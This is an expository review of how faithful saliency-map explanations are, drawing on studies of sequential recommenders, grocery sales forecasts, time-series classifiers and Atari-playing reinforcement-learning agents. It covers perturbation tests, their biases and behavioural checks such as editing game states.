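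## Saliency maps on sales forecasts and recommendation histories

Real viewing histories and sales records have no planted signal to check saliency maps against, so researchers remove parts of the input and measure how the model's output changes. In 2026, older general-purpose methods have done well in several such tests. The strength of this evidence depends on what the maps are compared with and what replaces the removed values.

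### Masking a viewing history

A sequential recommender predicts what a user will do next from the items they have already watched or bought. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya et al., 2026) compared ten explanation methods on such networks. In the KuaiRand dataset, the network receives a user's last 100 or 1,000 short videos and predicts whether they will watch the latest one for at least 18 seconds. In MovieLens, it predicts the next film from a history of 200.

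Blanking items produces histories that an ordinary network never met in training, so Pandey and colleagues trained each architecture twice. Network A learned from complete histories and supplies the saliency scores. Network B learned from histories in which each item had a 5% chance of being blank. The test sorts a history's items by A's scores, cuts the list into 20 equal groups, blanks one group at a time and records the probability that B gives to the target outcome. Let s_g be the mean score of group g, and y_g the mean probability over all test histories when that group is blank. The faithfulness coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two:

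c_f = Σ(s_g − s̄)(y_g − ȳ) / √(Σ(s_g − s̄)² × Σ(y_g − ȳ)²).

A correlation of −1 means that the probability falls linearly as the score of the blanked group rises, while 0 means that the scores have no linear relation to the effect of blanking.

| Network | Method | KuaiRand, 100 videos | KuaiRand, 1,000 videos | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
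| Convolutional | Grad-CAM | 0.067 | 0.458 | 0.021 |
| Plain transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| Plain transformer | Attention tracing | 0.930 | 0.178 | −0.951 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | 0.375 | 0.142 | −0.032 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| None | Random scores | −0.071 | 0.064 | −0.012 |

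Integrated gradients did well on all three tasks, though it was tested only on the convolutional network. It slightly outperformed TimeSliver, the network designed to be explainable, which scored between −0.841 and −0.961 (Akash Pandey is the lead author of both papers). Grad-CAM, a standard method for photographs, did no better than random scores.

The other methods in the table use attention weights, the numbers that set how much a transformer draws on each item. SASRec and BERT4Rec are widely used transformer recommenders. Attention tracing follows the weights back through the layers and treats the result as each item's importance. Grad-SAM first multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, so an item scores highly only if it both receives attention and affects the output. The gradient step made a large difference on KuaiRand. For the plain transformer with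 100 videos, attention tracing scored +0.930, meaning that blanking the most-attended videos left the probability higher than blanking the least-attended ones. One possible reason is that attention weights are never negative, so a video that lowers the probability can receive as much attention as one that raises it. On MovieLens the same method and architecture scored −0.951, so attention weights can't be trusted on a new dataset without a test.

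Grad-SAM became much less faithful on the plain transformer when histories grew long. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes attention weights add up to 1, because the weights become closer to equal as more items share them. But the decline was uneven, with scores of −0.946 at 300 videos, −0.368 at 500, −0.666 at 750 and −0.308 at 1,000. SASRec and BERT4Rec also use softmax, and their Grad-SAM scores were better at 1,000 videos than at 100, so length alone can't be the cause.

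The coefficient ignores the size of the effect, so a score near −1 is possible even if blanking barely moves the probability. It also averages over all histories before correlating, which can hide users for whom the map is wrong. In addition, the scores describe A but the probabilities come from B, and two training runs of the same architecture can produce models that rely on different inputs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained two LSTMs on the same engine data from different random starts, and the rankings from integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.63. The strong correlations for recommenders suggest that such differences largely average out in those models.

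### Thirty grocery series

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tests attribution on a single convolutional network. The network was trained on 174,685 series from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita, each recording the sales of one item in one store. It reads 90 days of sales, with promotion days marked, and forecasts the next 16 days.

Kechyn drew 30 series at random and ran two tests on each. The deletion test masks input positions from the highest saliency score to the lowest and measures how far the forecast moves. The insertion test starts from a fully masked input, reveals positions in the same order and measures how far the forecast remains from the original. Each test compares the resulting curve with one for a random order. The saliency order did better than the random order on both tests, by an average gap of 0.217 for deletion (p < 0.001) and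 0.271 for insertion (p < 0.01), and the results held across five random seeds.

Individual series varied widely around those averages, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps were normally distributed, the saliency order would do worse than random on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. A shop manager therefore has much less assurance about the explanation for a single item than about the method's average performance.

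The ranking that passed the tests appears to come from a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. The study's main proposal is a different method, which reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. Kechyn found that the gradient-based approximation can fail when its scores are added up by group. For an item almost always on promotion, positive and negative scores can cancel, so the network wrongly appears to ignore promotions.

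Random order is also a weak baseline. Recent days usually matter most to a forecast, so a rule that always picks the latest days might beat it too. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) provides indirect evidence of this. It tested explanations of the forecasting network MOMENT by replacing the top-ranked time steps with average values and counting how many of 72 forecast steps changed by clearly more than they did under control replacements.

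| Dataset | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 13.9% | 21.8% | 83.8% | 99.1% |
| Exchange rates | 17.3% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| Influenza | 17.0% | 15.6% | 76.1% | 67.1% |
| Weather | 7.4% | 54.2% | 48.5% | 96.3% |

Integrated gradients easily beat random scores on all four datasets, but the new method did better on three. The new method scores each time step with a running total of non-negative changes in the network's internal state. Such a total can move in only one direction along the time axis, so the method ranks steps by age, whatever the series contains. The published example puts most of the weight on recent steps. If the method works as its formula implies, ranking the latest steps first outperformed integrated gradients on three of the four datasets.

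Recency can't explain every good result. On KuaiRand, the average scores from integrated gradients were flat across the history, yet the coefficient was −0.972. Recency could still explain the grocery network's result, because Kechyn compared the saliency order only with a random one.

### Scores that depend on the class

The choice of replacement value can also favour one class over another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measured this for five saliency methods on four public datasets with a single variable. Their degradation score replaces time steps in two orders, lowest saliency first and highest saliency first, and averages the difference in the network's confidence over m stages:

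DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (confidence after i stages, lowest first − confidence after i stages, highest first).

A good map should give a clearly positive score. On FordA, a set of sensor recordings, occlusion got the dataset's highest score, 0.205, when zeros replaced the removed values. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the gap between the two classes' averages, and the score fell to −0.001. When both classes contribute equally, the average minus half the gap equals the worse class's score, so occlusion had scored about 0.41 on one class and about zero on the other.

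The proposed explanation is a learned bias in the network. Suppose the network associates flat stretches with class 0. Replacing steps in a class 1 series with zeros then pushes the prediction toward class 0, fastest when the replaced steps are the important ones. A series already in class 0 stays there whichever steps are overwritten, so the saliency map's score on that series is near zero even if the map is perfect.

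This makes rankings of methods unreliable. Suppose method P scores 0.4 on class 1 and 0 on class 0, while method Q scores 0.15 on both. On a balanced test set, P ranks higher, with an average of 0.20 to Q's 0.15. If 80% of the series belong to class 0, P's average drops to 0.08 and Q ranks higher, although the network and maps are unchanged. The replacement value can also reverse a ranking. On the Wafer dataset, with the InceptionTime network, occlusion ranked first of the five methods when zeros replaced the removed values (0.278) and last when random noise did (−0.204).

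A difference in scores between classes could still be real if the maps are better for one class. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight datasets whose planted patterns were stronger or longer in class 1 than in class 0. The maps overlapped the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The networks may use only the edges of some patterns, in which case even an accurate map would have low overlap. Even so, a good degradation score is weak evidence that a map highlights the planted pattern.

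More realistic replacements don't settle which method is best either. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored explanations once with generated segments that resemble real data and once with a neutral filler. On synthetic series, the paper's method scored 0.872 with the generated segments and −0.184 with the filler, while one competitor scored −0.298 and 0.548, respectively. The paper's method also uses generated segments to compute its explanations, which probably helps it in the first test.

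The recommendation benchmark is less prone to this problem. Blanks fell at random in B's training histories, so B should not have learned to associate them with either outcome. But the published coefficients pool the two KuaiRand outcomes, so ruling out a difference between the outcomes would require separate coefficients.

### A graph in place of a map

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) criticizes the scores produced by "flat" attribution, which gives each variable at each time one number without accounting for the other inputs through which that variable may act. Values in a time series depend on earlier values, so the paper argues that flat scores confuse an input that affects the forecast directly with one that only influences a later input.

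The proposed criterion uses a graph with a node for every input value and every forecast value. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the forecast still varies with that input once all the other inputs are known. One can turn a saliency map into such a graph by averaging its scores over the data and drawing an arrow wherever the average exceeds a threshold. The explanation is "DAG-faithful" if its graph implies the same independences as the network's own (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph, one whose arrows never form a loop). The paper derives two requirements from this:

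- An input with no arrow to the forecast must score zero.
- Two networks that give identical outputs on all realistic inputs must receive identical scores.

A chain of two time steps is enough to test the first requirement. Let

x₂ = 0.5x₁ + noise, f = 2x₂,

where x₁ and the noise average zero. The early value x₁ can affect the forecast only through x₂, so the correct graph has an arrow from x₂ and none from x₁. Take a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5, which gives f = 3.

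| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Occlusion, integrated gradients or Shapley values, with zeros for missing inputs | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values, with missing inputs estimated from known ones | 1 | 2 |

Most of the flat methods handle the chain correctly. Only the method in the last row assigns credit to x₁. When x₂ is missing, that method estimates it from x₁ as 0.5 × 2 = 1, which gives a forecast of 2. Adding x₁ first raises the forecast from 0 to 2, and adding it after x₂ changes nothing, so the average contribution of x₁ is 1.

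The paper's experiments agree with this calculation. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and two Shapley-based methods, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, all gave x₁ a score of zero on such a chain. Two other methods gave it nonzero scores, one of them only 0.01 from zero. These results conflict with the proof sketch for the paper's main theorem, in which both kinds of Shapley value give x₁ a nonzero score. FIT and WinIT, the specialized methods that fill gaps with plausible values, wrongly gave x₁ a score of zero even for a second network that used it directly.

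Whether crediting x₁ is an error depends on the intervention. If someone edits x₁ in the data and leaves x₂ alone, the forecast stays at 3. If x₁ had really been 0 and the noise the same, x₂ would have been 0.5 and the forecast 1. Someone debugging the network needs the first answer, while someone asking which past event led to the forecast may want the second.

The second requirement concerns inputs that are exact copies. Remove the noise, so that x₂ = 0.5x₁ always, and compare f = 2x₂ with

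h = 2x₂ + (x₂ − 0.5x₁).

The bracket is zero on all real data, so f and h give the same output there. Their gradients with respect to x₁ differ, at 0 for f and −0.5 for h, and the paper counts this against every gradient method. But the gradients reflect a real difference between the networks, since if a faulty sensor reports x₁ = 0 while x₂ = 1, f gives 2 and h gives 3.

The graph also handles exact copies badly. Knowing either x₁ or x₂ fixes the other, so the forecast doesn't vary with either input once the other is known. By the paper's definition, neither should get an arrow, even though together they determine the forecast completely. The paper draws an arrow from x₂ anyway. Occlusion gives each of two identical frames a score of zero for the same reason.

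The paper recommends replacing the flat map with an array that has one number for each combination of source variable, target variable and time. With one variable and one forecast step, that array is the same size as a flat map, so the format alone can't solve the problem. The paper leaves open how to compute numbers that meet both requirements. Its argument is a good reason not to read a saliency map as a diagram of which events influence which, but it doesn't show that flat scores are wrong about which inputs a network uses.

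### One item per step

In the synthetic benchmark of 2020, saliency maps usually identified the right moment but marked nearly every variable as important. Recommendation histories have one item per step, so the good results there might arise only because there are no variables to tell apart. A recommender represents each item as a long vector, but Pandey and colleagues combined the scores along that vector into one number per item. Li and colleagues likewise scored only time steps. A map that identified the right moments could therefore have done well in both studies even if it never identified the right variables.

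Saliency maps can fail even with the advantage of one value per step, depending on the method and the network. Grad-CAM and attention tracing failed on recommendation histories, and plain gradients did badly on Baer and colleagues' single-variable recordings. For InceptionTime on FordA, with zeros replacing the removed values, plain gradients had a degradation score of −0.096, compared with 0.173 for integrated gradients.

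Some good results also come from inputs with many variables. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saliency methods on hospital patients' diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time. Integrated gradients beat random scores in all nine combinations of three networks and three prediction tasks. An attention method that uses gradients, much as Grad-SAM does, beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where the network had attention. In the engine data of Nguyen and colleagues, a network uses readings from many sensors to predict how many more cycles a jet engine will last. Setting the top-scoring 20% of readings to zero moved the prediction by about 36 cycles when integrated gradients chose the readings and 35 when occlusion did. The same test with attention scores moved it by 13, but those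 scores came from a different network and could not distinguish between sensors.

These studies show that a map can be useful when there are many variables, but not that it picks the right variables. Suppose the signal occupies 10 variables at 10 moments in a grid of 50 by 50, or 4% of the cells. A map that marks the right 10 moments across all 50 variables selects 500 cells, of which 20% carry signal. Deleting those cells removes signal five times as fast as deleting cells at random, so the map would beat random order while still making the mistake found in 2020.

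A better control would keep each moment's scores but shuffle them among the variables. If the deletion result stayed the same, the map would have located only the moment, not the variable. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report such a comparison, so their results don't show whether the maps identified the right laboratory test or sensor.

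## Saliency maps on Atari-playing agents

From about 2015, researchers made saliency maps for agents that play Atari 2600 games, simple console games that became a standard test for reinforcement learning. Researchers can test these maps in a way that hospital records do not allow, by changing the game, letting the agent play on and seeing whether it behaves as the map suggested, but for several years hardly anyone did so.

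### Gradients, masked objects and blurred patches

A single frame shows where a ball is but not where it is heading, so most Atari agents receive a stack of the last four frames. Gradient saliency uses the same formula as for a single image. It takes the derivative of the action scores with respect to every pixel in the stack and produces one map per frame. Adding the four maps together can hide pixels that the network uses. If an output equals a pixel's current brightness minus its brightness one frame ago, a crude detector of movement, the two derivatives are +1 and −1. They sum to 0, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores the pixel, while their absolute values sum to 2.

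Grad-CAM needs equally little change. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) replaced the class score with the score of the action the agent chose.

Object masking scores whole objects. A program finds an object, such as the ball or an enemy, by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour and records how the network's Q-values change. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted future reward if the agent takes action a in state s.

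Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of agents hard to read and used a form of occlusion that blurs the screen instead of covering it. To score the location (i, j), they replace the current frame I with

I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M,

where B is a blurred copy of the frame and M is a mask that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away. A ball inside the mask becomes a smudge, so the network can no longer place it exactly, and the blur adds no sharp edges of the kind a grey square would. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the output, computed separately for the policy and the value function:

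S_π = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².

Here u is the list of raw action scores, which the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the frame around every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network for an 80-by-80-pixel frame.

Because S_π is computed from raw scores, the saliency map can be brighter where blurring makes no difference to the agent's choice than where it changes the choice. Suppose a policy gives three actions the scores (2, 1, 0), which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If blurring one region raises all three scores by 1, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores, but S_π is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. If blurring another region changes the scores to (1, 2, 0), the agent now prefers a different action, but S_π is only ½(1 + 1) = 1.

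### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often clear a narrow channel through the wall. The ball then passes through and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, destroying bricks in quick succession. To an observer, this strategy looks like planning.

Greydanus and colleagues expected the site of a future tunnel to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the value map showed little activity at first. Twenty frames later, it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

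Greydanus and colleagues had firmer evidence that blurring can show what an agent relies on. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The two kinds of agent had clearly different saliency maps in all three games tested. The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust player after watching plain videos, and 58.1% did so after watching videos with maps.

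That test only had to show where the information came from. A bright patch on the bricks likewise means that blurring those bricks changes the value estimate. It can't show that the network represents a tunnel as such, or that the agent steers the ball toward one.

Dark patches on a saliency map are no easier to interpret than bright ones. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's saliency map highlighted little besides its own paddle, and not the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits the game's predictability. But the agent has a recurrent memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the memory still holds the ball's earlier positions. The opponent's paddle also shows roughly where the ball is, because the game moves that paddle to follow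 the ball. The ball could therefore matter a great deal to the agent and still have a saliency close to zero, just as two identical frames each score close to zero when they are blanked one at a time, because the remaining frame holds the same information.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that some Pong agents do depend on the opponent's paddle. Their agents scored well and the maps suggested sensible reasons for each move, so this shortcut only became clear when the researchers changed the game. They hid the opponent's paddle, which kept playing unseen, and the agents could no longer even catch the ball.

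### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers to see how often researchers had tested their interpretations of saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, drawn from 11 papers, that rested on such maps. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation. Only three claims came with further experiments. In one of these experiments, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent left the pellet uneaten and continued with the moves it had made in training.

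Some of the other claims are hard to test. It is unclear what observation would count against the claim that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its target, or that a submarine agent mistakes a diver for an enemy. Weitkamp and colleagues suggested a more modest explanation for why an agent kept running out of oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest. Their maps showed no strong activity on the oxygen bar, which they thought could mean that the agent had never connected an empty bar with the end of the game. They did not test this by editing the bar and watching what the agent does.

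Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each story as a falsifiable claim that a certain object is salient, and therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so moves the paddle to send the ball there.

### Changing the pixels and changing the game

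A game program keeps a hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks, and draws the screen from it. Blurring changes the image but not the state, and Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. If one instead edits the state and lets the program redraw the screen, the result is an image that the game can produce. Such an edit may preserve the concept under study. For example, a tunnel through the bricks remains a tunnel when the whole wall is moved. An edit may also change more than intended, since moving the player's character alters its distance from every enemy.

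Ordinary Atari software makes it difficult to edit a game's state. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three games in *Toybox* so that a researcher can pause play, change the state and resume. Atrey and colleagues used these versions to test three hypotheses about agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They computed gradient, blur and object-masking maps for each hypothesis.

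In the first test, they shifted the Breakout wall sideways. They reasoned that if the agent recognizes tunnels, the tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. The pattern also changed when the ball, paddle and bricks were mirrored together, which keeps their relative positions. They concluded that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location and not simply on its presence.

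The second test concerned the score displayed on the Amidar screen, which was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route. They edited the display in four ways, by resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or counting down from 3,000. The reward over 1,000 steps changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, and the erratic displays hurt it most. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the frozen score to 0.274 for the resets, so one change accounted for at most 7.5% of the variation in the other.

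Atrey and colleagues mistakenly describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although their own results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. They also appear to have treated 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations, which makes the p-values too low. Their procedure created some of the correlation too. When an agent died early, they set its saliency to zero and held its reward constant for the remaining steps, so both measures departed from the original game at the same time. The link between saliency and performance was therefore weak, and perhaps weaker than the correlations indicate.

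In the third test, enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first measured each of the five enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies nearer or farther away. A negative correlation between saliency and distance means that closer enemies were more salient.

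| Saliency method | Correlation with distance, ordinary play | Correlation with distance, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blur | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five |

Atrey and colleagues report no real relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency for any method. This fits the object-masking results, but in ordinary play the blur maps gave nearby enemies higher saliency, consistently though not strongly. The pattern mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies, which suggests that something else about the game produced it. The blur maps still gave a correlation of −0.126 (p = 0.01) for the enemy with the most data, but one such result among five enemies could easily be chance.

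### What a failed test refutes

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring what an agent might be doing but not for explaining it. Their reasoning depends on an explicit assumption that the relation between a learned representation and its saliency stays the same when the game changes, because a trained network's weights are fixed.

This does not follow even for an agent that recognizes tunnels. Saliency measures how much a region affects the current output, and a tunnel can affect it more at one moment than at another. Suppose a value network adds 1 to its estimate for a tunnel that the ball is about to enter and 0.2 for a tunnel that the ball is far from. Blurring the tunnel away removes these amounts, so the formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives scores of 0.5 and 0.02. The tunnel is 25 times brighter in the first map than in the second, although the network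 recognizes it equally well both times.

Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the wall answers this objection, but if the saliency pattern doesn't follow the tunnel, there are two possible explanations. Either the map misses something the network uses, or the network treats the two sides of the screen differently and the map correctly reflects that. Only the agent's play can show which is true. If the agent directs the ball to the mirrored tunnel as readily as to the original, the map is wrong. If it no longer does, the story about the tunnel was wrong and the map may have been right.

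Tosch and colleagues had run such a behavioural test on another Breakout agent. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel that one more hit would finish, and timed how long the agent took to hit the last brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should do this about equally well on the left and the right. This agent cleared one central column very quickly and a few bricks nearby somewhat more slowly, while the rest took about equally long. It sent the ball to the same predictable places whatever the wall looked like. If Atrey and colleagues' agent played the same way, a faithful map should change when the wall moves, and their first test is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, not against the map. It likely did play the same way, but this is not established because the two agents were trained with different algorithms.

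Tosch and colleagues observed that the enemies in Amidar travel in fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. An agent can therefore survive by learning a safe route and its timing, without reacting to how close an enemy is. A faithful saliency map of that agent would show no effect of enemy distance. Editing the game state to move an enemy also creates a situation that the fixed loops could never produce, so the edited state may fall outside what the agent saw in training.

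In the score test, the maps correctly showed that the network used the score, since tampering with it changed how well the agent played. But the score's brightness on the map didn't predict how much a given change would hurt performance. A map made at one frame describes the next action, whereas the reward over 1,000 steps also depends on where that action leads.

### Five occlusion methods compared

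Hypotheses about tunnels and enemies require someone to interpret the maps. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) avoided this in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* by scoring the maps automatically. They trained agents on Ms Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout with the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm and computed maps for 1,000 states of each game. They tested plain occlusion, the blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the screen into patches and fits a simple linear model to the effects of deleting them. SARFA is designed to isolate what matters for the chosen move.

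Most methods passed the first test, a repeat of Adebayo and colleagues' randomization check. LIME's maps kept similar outlines throughout, probably because its image patches don't depend on the agent's weights. The blur method had a more serious problem, since its maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized, even though that layer determines which action the agent takes.

The formula for the score may explain why randomizing the output weights can leave the map largely unchanged. Let d be the change that blurring causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the output weights, so that S_π = ½‖Wd‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score is ½mσ²‖d‖², where m is the number of actions. This average doesn't depend on the direction of d, so the map shows only where blurring changes the hidden layer most, which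 may look much like the original map. Summing over all actions averages out the weights of any particular action. Huber and colleagues changed the method to score only the chosen action, and its maps then depended strongly on the output layer, as they should.

For faithfulness, they used an insertion test, because they judged deletion too similar to the way occlusion maps are made. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, and a larger area under the curve of the network's output means a better map. They measured two outputs, because a Q-value mixes two things. The value of the state raises or lowers all the Q-values together, while the advantage is how much better one action is than the others. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the results for Ms Pac-Man:

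| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one version) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method scored best in every column. When noise hid the pixels, most methods did worse than a random map on the Q-value, and on Frostbite and Space Invaders a random map beat every method on the advantage. Plain occlusion did so well with black mainly because it also uses black to make its maps. When Huber and colleagues switched it to grey, its Q-value score with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, while its scores with black fell to about the level of a random map. Each map describes how the network responds to one way of removing information,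 as with the time series where switching between zeros and noise reversed the ranking.

The difference between state value and advantage is more useful to know because it comes from the agent, not the test. Every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score display, which indicates how well a game is going but often has little bearing on the next move. A map of everything that affects the agent's estimate of state value is therefore a poor way to find out why the agent moved left. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) still describes the validation of agents' saliency maps as an open gap.

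### Explaining the action or the reward

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that explaining the chosen action may also be the wrong aim for a saliency map. It calls the usual approach action matching, because that approach looks for the parts of the screen the agent needs to produce the same action. But during training the agent receives rewards for results, with no label for the correct action. A car that steers left by either 0.12 or 0.15 avoids a collision and earns the same reward, so a map that accounts for the exact angle includes details irrelevant to the goal.

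Their second example is less convincing. One agent must catch a ball and another must avoid a ball, and both move right on the same screen. Yang and colleagues argue that action matching would give both moves the same explanation. But the agents would have different weights, so their saliency maps could differ even when they choose the same action.

Their alternative trains a second network to produce a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The original policy receives the masked screen and chooses an action ã, which may differ from its usual action a. The mask network learns to maximize

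−D(R(s, a), R(s, ã)) − α‖m‖₁,

where D measures the distance between the two rewards and the last term penalizes large masks. One can't differentiate through a game's reward, so Yang and colleagues train the mask network by reinforcement learning too.

On Atari games, masks trained to match rewards and masks trained to match actions scored almost the same. When the agent for the racing game Enduro saw only the pixels kept by the reward-matching mask, it scored 2,802, compared with 2,755 for the action-matching mask, 1,741 for an occlusion map and 820 for a gradient map. On Space Invaders, the two learned masks scored 738 and 740. Both had an advantage over the other maps because they were trained to keep the policy working on masked screens. Rewards are also rare in some games. Yang and colleagues found a non-zero reward on only 1.36% of steps in Pong, so on almost all steps the two rewards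 being compared will be zero whatever the mask hides. They also describe a version that compares rewards over several steps, which should reduce this problem.

The masks for the two targets differed more clearly in Duckietown, a driving simulator. Its lane has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle, and the reward favours driving on the right. The action-matching mask highlighted all three lines, while the reward-matching mask usually highlighted only the right-hand one. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines one at a time and let the original policy drive. Its reward stayed about the same without the yellow line, dropped slightly without the left line and dropped sharply without the right line.

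Yang and colleagues call the highlighting of the yellow line redundant, which is correct in the sense that the agent does not need the line to earn its reward. But the line helped reproduce the agent's exact steering. With the yellow line missing, the actions chosen from masked screens matched the usual actions less closely, and with two extra yellow lines they matched more closely. An action-matching map that includes the line may therefore be entirely faithful to the network. Neither kind of map can replace the other. Yang and colleagues accept that action-matching maps help people predict what an agent will do, and they compare the reward-matching regions to a "safety boundary", meaning what must stay visible for the agent to perform as expected.

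### Saliency tracked through training

More recent work draws fewer conclusions from any single map. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sum the saliency over each object's pixels, average over the same 50 screens each time and repeat the measurement as training proceeds. Any change in the result must therefore come from the network's weights. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, and they repeat the key measurements with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

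*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier comparison, from 2021, in which agents' saliency maps grew closer to where human players look as the agents learned. However, a map can resemble human gaze without being faithful to the network. Beylier and colleagues instead compared saliency with the agents' behaviour.

Ten agents were trained on Breakout with each of four algorithms. Early in training, saliency moved from the bricks and on-screen score to the ball and paddle in all of them, before their performance improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of saliency climbed to about 60% for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

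Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of them. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of one frame, because the saliency shares correctly separated the agents that would fail from those that would not, and the control shows that not every colour change does the same damage.

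They also found a likely cause in DQN's replay buffer, which stores past transitions so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. Enlarging the buffer raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25% to about 60% and made the agents more vulnerable to recoloured bricks. Other differences between DQN and A2C can't explain this result, because the comparison stays within one algorithm. However, there were only three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

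A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball earned rewards, and in another the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second. Beylier and colleagues gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both, and the agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Much of this was predictable from the rewards alone. The saliency was more informative in the first variant, where the unrewarded ball still received a noticeable share of it and the agents sometimes went for that ball.

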